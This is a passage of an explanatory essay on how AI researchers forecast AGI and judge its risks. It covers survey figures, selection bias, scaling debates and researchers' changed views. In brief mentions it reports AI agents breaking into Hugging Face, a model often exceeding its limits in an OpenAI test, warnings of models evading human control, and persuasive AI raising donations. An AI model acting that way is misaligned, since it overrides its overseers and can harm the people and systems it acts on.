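The researchers Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 expected AGI much sooner. 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Only 103 people took part, so that total has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts now say even superintelligence may arrive in 2027, because AI is speeding up research.

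Experts have no track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, but they have made predictions about nearer events. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. Alpöge chose the approach to its proof, so whether AI solved it is debatable, but 30% now looks too low.

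Epoch AI compared forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about whether such scores will lead to machines that can do everything.

### How wording and selection change the answers

The two dates from December 2024 are 56 years apart. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps people think of translating or programming when asked about "every task", and of nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation".

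Wording also matters for the best-known result, on the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This covers more than extinction, since people could survive and still lose control of their future for good. In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A few high answers pull the mean up. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%.

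Researchers' answers vary widely around the median. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers in the 2024 survey ran from 1% to 25%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is consistent with the 10% figure, since a person can see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry more about the fraud and fake videos she reads about every week.

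People also choose whether to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), refused to take part in 2023 because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024 only about 10% of the researchers invited replied. Suppose that 30% of all researchers see at least a 10% risk and that they are two and a half times as likely to reply as the others. They would then make up

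(0.3 × 2.5)/(0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7) = 52%

of the replies. In the actual survey, 51% saw a risk of at least 10%. Nobody has shown that worried researchers were keener to reply, but a low response rate leaves room for it. The sample probably also contained too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences where the organisers found names. If those people expect faster progress, as their public statements suggest, that would have made the median date too late.

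Kauk also put the risk question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' had. But 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were probably repeating what people had written. Because the models were trained on similar text, their answers are not 241 independent opinions.

### Whether today's methods are enough

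According to The Decoder, the AAAI surveyed 475 researchers, 67% of whom worked in universities, for a report published in March 2025. TechSpot reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, who worked on the report, thought the benefits of scaling in the usual sense had already shrunk. Dietterich expected AI systems to assist with research and programming without replacing a single person. Both remarks appear in Lrytas' *DI mokslininkai skeptiškai vertina tai, kad šiuolaikiniai modeliai padės sukurti bendrąjį dirbtinį* (2025).

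The proofs of 2026 make Dietterich's prediction look too cautious, but they don't show that the 76% were wrong, because the question was about scaling and recent models have also learned from rewards on problems whose answers can be checked. Many researchers still think something is missing. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% of the same group thought AGI was here or less than five years away, at least 18% must think that breakthrough is close or has already happened. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the share who think superintelligence needs a breakthrough at 69.6%.

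Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of language models. Fortune (2025) reported that most academics in the field seemed to agree with him. He argues that text contains too little information about the world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that her eyes send her brain two million bytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. By that age she knows from experience how things fall, slide and break, while the model has only been trained on descriptions. LeCun wants to train networks to predict what will happen in the physical world, so that a machine can predict the results of an action before taking it.

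LeCun's argument fits the robots, which still struggle with bottles that a child could carry, but it fits mathematics badly. GPT-6 Astra solved two of Erdős's problems without needing to know how bottles slide, and a machine could outthink people at AI research without that knowledge too. LeCun has also argued that a model's small errors accumulate as it writes, as they do in a robot that copies people. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to go back and check its own steps, which weakens that objection considerably.

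Gary Marcus objects that language models are unreliable. They produce confident-sounding falsehoods, and they can fail on cases unlike those in their training. He often compares them to self-driving cars, which performed impressively in demonstrations many years before they could carry passengers without a driver, because unusual situations kept turning up. An unreliable model can still be very useful if something else catches its mistakes, as Lean does for proofs, but no comparable checker exists for legal advice. The Lean example also supports part of Marcus's case, because he has long wanted to combine neural networks with programs that, like Lean, follow explicit rules.

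### Hinton's argument about copies

Hinton thinks that digital networks have an advantage over brains that will only grow. Suppose a company makes 1,000 identical copies of a network and gives each copy different books to learn from. The training program works out how each copy's weights should change, averages the changes and applies the average to all of them:

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀₀)/1000

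Every copy has now learned something from all the books. This works because the copies are identical, so each weight does the same job in all of them. No two brains have the same connections, so a surgeon can't pass on her skill by giving someone else the strengths of her connections. She has to explain and demonstrate, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits of information. Copies of a large network can share changes to billions of weights at once.

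Companies already train large models this way, so Hinton's argument helps explain how one model can learn from more text than anyone could read. It applies less after training, because a model's weights don't change in use, so a million copies at work don't automatically pool what they find out. Identical copies also share their weaknesses. Every copy of KataGo could be beaten by the same trick with the ring of stones, whereas a thousand human players would probably not all have had the same blind spot.

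### Whether ability would bring power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving but doubt that this will give it power. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* defines power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, which comes from their tools, knowledge and institutions. On this view, a very clever machine gets only as much power as people give it, and people can use AI to increase their own power.

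They also expect AI to spread slowly. A new method has to become a product, and then people have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange their factories. Hospitals and airlines also need evidence that a new system is safe, which slows them further. So even if a laboratory had an excellent AI doctor tomorrow, most patients might not see it for many years.

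This argument is good for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own systems at once, as Anthropic did when it let Claude write most of its code. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also didn't need anyone to give them power. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better security, one of the defences they recommend, would have stopped the agents.

One of their predictions already looks doubtful. They wrote that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, Claude raised donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Participants were only giving away part of a £1 bonus, though, so the prediction may still hold for larger sacrifices.

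### How dangerous it would be

In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives higher figures from the same month. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because the periods and conditions differ, these figures can't be used to rank the researchers by how alarmed they are.

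Some researchers decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that one group thought too little was known. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60–80%, while others considered the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

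Bengio worries most about systems that act instead of only answering questions. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models that could evade human control were "on the horizon", International Business Times reports. LeCun replies to such warnings that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. He thinks that desire evolved in social animals, and that engineers can leave it out of machines and build in limits. Samuel would have agreed. But a machine may exceed its limits simply because doing so helps with its task, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did in OpenAI's test. LeCun could reply that the more capable Astra never did so.

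Researchers also disagree about how fast AI should progress. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred faster progress, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% were content with the current pace. In October 2026, nearly 40% of Cybernews's respondents wanted to slow the most powerful systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The Cybernews figures are consistent with the "more than half" that *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November. The two surveys' samples are too different to prove a shift in opinion, but some people at the companies now express similar views. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes, in a post quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026).

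### Researchers who changed their minds

Hinton had expected machines to take 30 to 50 years or more to outthink people in general. In 2023 he left Google and said that until very recently he had thought the danger was "a long way off", TRT World reports. He had compared language models with the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. The largest models then had perhaps one trillion, yet GPT-4 knew far more facts than any person, so he concluded that the networks might have the better learning method. The comparison is suggestive, but GPT-4 had also read far more than any person, and a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction as many words.

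Bengio changed his mind because AI gained abilities sooner than he had expected. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and he now thinks it may take only a few years. Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, said in September 2026 that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

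Disappointment can also change minds. Lovely reports in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo* that after GPT-5's poor reception in 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said events had in effect disproved the idea of imminent AGI. But the time horizons METR measured kept rising steeply after GPT-5, so a single release is a poor guide to the trend.

### Who stands to gain

Companies can profit from frightening claims about their own products. Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Fortune that the companies have made big investments that "have to pay off", and that calling a system too dangerous for anyone else to run is one way to attract attention. This motive explains an executive's warning better than it explains a resignation like that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and insisted that his former colleagues' fears were "not a marketing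 stunt".

Doubters have financial interests too. Aidan Gomez, who in 2023 dismissed extinction warnings as "detached from the reality" of what the models could do, runs Cohere, a company that sells them. LeCun left Meta and founded a company to build the kind of system he recommends in place of language models, so he gains if investors come to share his doubts. Hinton has invested in Cohere, and in 2023 he said he had no plans to withdraw his money. He would probably lose some of it if his warnings led governments to restrict language models.
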